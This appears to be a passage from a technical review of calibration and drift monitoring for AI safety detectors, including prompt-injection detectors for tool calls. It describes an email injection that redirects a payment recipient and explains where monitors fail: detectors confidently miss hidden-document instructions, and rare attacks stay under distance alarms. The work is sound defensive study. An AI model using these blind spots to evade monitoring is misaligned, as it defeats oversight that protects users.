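This keeps the long-run violation rate near the target whatever weights the method uses. After T steps, the rate differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ), which is 0.018 for T = 5,000 in this example. Even deliberately bad weights satisfy the bound, so a good long-run rate is no evidence that drift weights work. The rate can be much worse over shorter periods. By the same reasoning, with γ = 0.01, any stretch can contain up to about 102 more violations than the target rate implies, so 200 consecutive responses could include 122 violations instead of 20.

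The weights can improve these shorter periods. For a fixed level, the paper bounds the violation probability for the current prompt by α plus 2Λ times the weighted average distance from past prompts to the current one. Λ is the most that the distribution of losses can change, in total variation, per unit of distance between prompts. The average distance is the W1 distance between the weighted past prompts and a point mass at the current prompt. It is large whenever prompts are varied, so it doesn't measure drift alone. Giving more weight to similar prompts reduces it but also reduces the effective sample size.

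PromptShift-CRC weights past prompts by their similarity to the current one and relies more on recent prompts when the current one is unlike the past. Opoku and Banahene compared it with a simpler method that uses the same update but weights all prompts in a recent window equally. They tested both on simulated streams and on outputs from small language models that answered exam questions or continued potentially toxic text. For a fair comparison, they varied the simpler method's window length and compared violation rates where both methods' predicted limits were equally tight.

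After a shift, the two methods' average violation rates differed by at most 0.0055 in every setting. DtACI, an existing method that combines several values of γ, did as well or better in most settings. The weights gave no consistent gain, even in tests designed in advance to favour them. PromptShift-CRC's one advantage was that it performed about as well as a middling choice of window without the operator having to choose one.

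All these methods need each response's loss before the next update, so a service that audits a few runs a week would update far more slowly.

### Measured shift and violations in tool calls

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) score the individual fields of a tool call. An email that an agent reads may contain hidden instructions to change the recipient of a payment. Text from that email may legitimately appear in the body of a reply, but it should never set a recipient, a password or a command. Their detector compares each field with the untrusted text and the user's request, and allows the field if its score is below a threshold.

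The method sets a separate threshold for each role, such as recipient or message content, because an overall limit can hide failures in rare roles. If recipients and similar targets make up 12% of fields, an overall violation rate of 1% could mean that attackers control about 8% of the targets. Separate thresholds need enough labels for each role. With five labelled fields in a role, the lowest violation rate the method can certify is 1/6, or about 17%, so it pools rare roles.

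For drift, the paper proves that a fixed threshold's violation rate is at most its original budget plus the total variation distance between old and new cases. Rahman and colleagues added increasing noise to the detector's scores on recorded runs from four language models. The correlation between the measured distance and the violation rate was 0.19 for one fixed threshold shared by all roles and 0.10 for fixed thresholds set by role. A straight-line prediction from the measured distance would therefore explain less than 4% of the variation in violations for the shared threshold and 1% for the thresholds set by role.

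The paper recommends recalibrating when total variation approaches 0.41, the distance at which violations under a role's fixed threshold exceeded the 2% budget. The theorem doesn't support this rule, because at that distance it allows a violation rate of up to 43%. Total variation counts every change in the scores, while violations rise only when manipulated fields fall below the threshold. Noise that raises the scores of manipulated fields, or affects only legitimate fields, increases total variation, and would increase W1, without adding violations.

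A trigger threshold can be useful even when the correlation is weak, because violations could stay near zero up to 0.41 and then rise in a few runs. But Rahman and colleagues found the crossing point in the same data and don't report how many harmful shifts the rule catches or how many false alarms it gives. They also report that the fixed thresholds by role kept violations between 0.5% and 1.0% at all nine noise levels. Individual runs might have exceeded the budget while the averages stayed below it, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

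Recalibration didn't always help. In eight other tests with new attacks or new language models, all results with fixed per-role thresholds stayed within the 2% budget, compared with 97.5% of results after recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions.

Rare attacks are even harder to monitor. In the benchmark, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack. If attackers reached only 1% of fields in deployment, the violation rate would stay below a 2% budget even if every attack succeeded, and a change in the attacks could shift the overall distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation. The paper also offers a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, which requires an operator to collect examples of attacks.

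### When an update changes the embeddings

Many safety classifiers take a language model's embedding of a text as their input. A new version of the language model may embed the same text differently, so the classifier's inputs drift even if users don't change. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with a classifier for toxic comments. They scaled each embedding to length 1, then added random noise, added a fixed vector or rotated the embedding, instead of using real model updates.

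At a noise level of σ = 0.028, the classifier's AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, the level of random guessing. Below σ = 0.01, AUC fell by less than 5%. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence, the probability the classifier gave to its own answer, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors.

The paper describes σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, which is true only for a fixed vector of length 0.02. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.60 and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports an AUC near 0.5 for all three kinds of change at their largest size, which is puzzling for a fixed vector. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes every score's log-odds by almost the same amount, so it should hardly affect the ranking. Sahoo and colleagues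 acknowledge that they don't know how much real updates change the embeddings.

A W1 alarm on the scores would have detected the change, although these failures are described as silent. The average confidence fell by 0.12, so W1 between the old and new confidences is at least 0.12. Converting scores to confidences can't increase W1, so W1 between the old and new scores is also at least 0.12. This is well above the noise floor, which is at most 0.013 with 2,000 comments in each sample.

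The alarm would not have shown whether the classifier had failed or the comments had changed. Before updating the embedding model, the operator can test the classifier without waiting for new labels. A stored comment's toxicity doesn't depend on the embedding model, so the operator can embed the labelled reference comments with the new model and measure the classifier's AUC. If the AUC has dropped to 0.50, the operator can retrain the classifier on the new embeddings with the old labels.

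### Detectors that miss attacks confidently

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, text written to make a language model depart from its task. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of input. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% for one detector on well-known attack styles to 97% for another on instructions hidden in documents. On the attacks they missed, the detectors gave an average probability of at least 0.99 that the text was harmless.

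This high confidence is largely due to the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A detector misses an attack only if the attack's score is below the threshold, so its confidence in every miss is at least 97.2%. The misses still matter in practice, because the two larger detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the hidden instructions that changed the behaviour of two test models.

Biswas also shows how an overall calibration error can hide these misses. On a set of 838 documents, 60 of which contained hidden scams or misinformation, one detector had a calibration error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall figure was low because most of the documents were harmless. However, the error on attacks alone doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that gave every document a 0.07 probability of being an attack, roughly the overall share of attacks, would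 be calibrated but still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks.

A distance alarm could have detected the move from short prompts to documents. One detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts but 40% of harmless documents, so the KS statistic between the two sets of scores would be at least 0.39. W1 would depend on how far the scores had risen above the threshold. But once a service handles documents routinely, an alarm on the scores can't detect attacks that the detector misses. If attacks that score below 0.028 replace 1% of the documents, and the harmless documents they replace also scored below 0.028, W1 changes by at most 0.0003.

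Some detectors need recalibration, while others need retraining. Biswas also used a general language model as a detector. On attacks that hide instructions in documents to change a model's task, it had an AUC of 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. It ranked documents well but its threshold was too strict, so recalibration could recover many of the missed attacks. A conventional detector had an AUC of 0.424 on the same attacks, which is worse than random guessing, so it needs retraining. Labelled attacks are needed to tell which repair a detector requires.

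### Using drift to choose a threshold

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses drift to decide how cautious a system should be. Its language models choose from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a support request. A separate risk model estimates the risk that the choice is wrong, using signals such as the margin between the top two options. The system answers only if this risk score is below a threshold.

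The drift measure is the distance from a new input's embedding to its nearest neighbours among stored inputs, so unlike W1, it can be applied to a single input. If the input is close to a known type of data, the system uses the threshold for that type. If it isn't, or if a drift alarm is active for the whole stream, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one set on familiar data and the other on deliberately shifted data.

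Saeed and colleagues keep the distance out of the risk score because an unfamiliar input isn't always a difficult one. Banking requests, which had 77 possible categories, were both unfamiliar and difficult, while some requests in new categories were easy. General-knowledge questions resembled the familiar data, but the models often got them wrong.

Their experiments support this choice. They tested two sizes of model on nine kinds of shifted data with three random seeds and three limits on the error rate, making 81 tests per model. Including drift in the risk score raised the number of tests that exceeded the limit from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Drift alone barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

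Using drift to choose the threshold also helped little. With a single threshold set on familiar data, the larger model exceeded 9 error limits and the smaller one exceeded 18. Choosing the threshold by drift left the first number at 9 and reduced the second to 16. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better, reducing the numbers to 4 and 7, but the larger model then answered fewer shifted inputs. With a 10% limit on errors, the share it answered fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. The researchers found this rule only after examining the results and recommend testing it on new data.

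The most successful drift alarm in the study was a chi-squared test on the model's answers, which compared how often the model chose each option in a window of 50 cases with how often it had chosen that option before. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in the frequency of the correct options, which detectors based on embeddings or confidence missed. W1 can measure the same change if the distance between any two different options is set to 1, which makes it equal to total variation. Saeed and colleagues report that these changes didn't reduce accuracy. The smaller model's calibration error was about 0.046 on the changed data and 0.018 on familiar data, but the changed test sets were smaller, which tends to inflate calibration error.
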